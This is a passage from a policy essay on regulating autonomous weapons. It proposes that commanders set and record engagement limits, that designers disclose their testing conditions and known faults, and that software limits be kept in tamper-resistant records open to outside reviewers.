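A general maximum for time and area is probably unachievable. It would be more practical to require designers to make the weapon accept limits it cannot exceed by itself, and to require the commander to set and record those limits before each activation. The record should include the number of engagements, counted for the whole group when several weapons work together. Investigators could then compare what the commander approved with what happened. The record would also have to include any permission to enlarge the area during the flight, so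 that the commander assesses the larger area from the start.

A duty to disclose may make the dispute over "predictable" easier to resolve, because designers and armies would not have to agree on a definition. Designers could state the conditions in which they had tested the weapon and the errors they had found, and armies could pass this on to the people who use it. A commander would then know that the recogniser had not been tested in snow, and an operator would know about a fault like Patriot's timing error. Companies would resist publishing such details, and an enemy could exploit them, so the duty would have to be limited to informing users, with independent reviewers checking the disclosures in confidence.

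Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. Reviewers can examine a receiver or a separate fuze battery in a sample weapon, and investigators can look for such parts in wreckage. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, Ukrainian investigators reported finding no antennas. A limit in software is harder to check because an army can change it the night before an attack. Rules about software therefore need to require records that are difficult to alter, and states would have to let somebody outside the launching unit read them.
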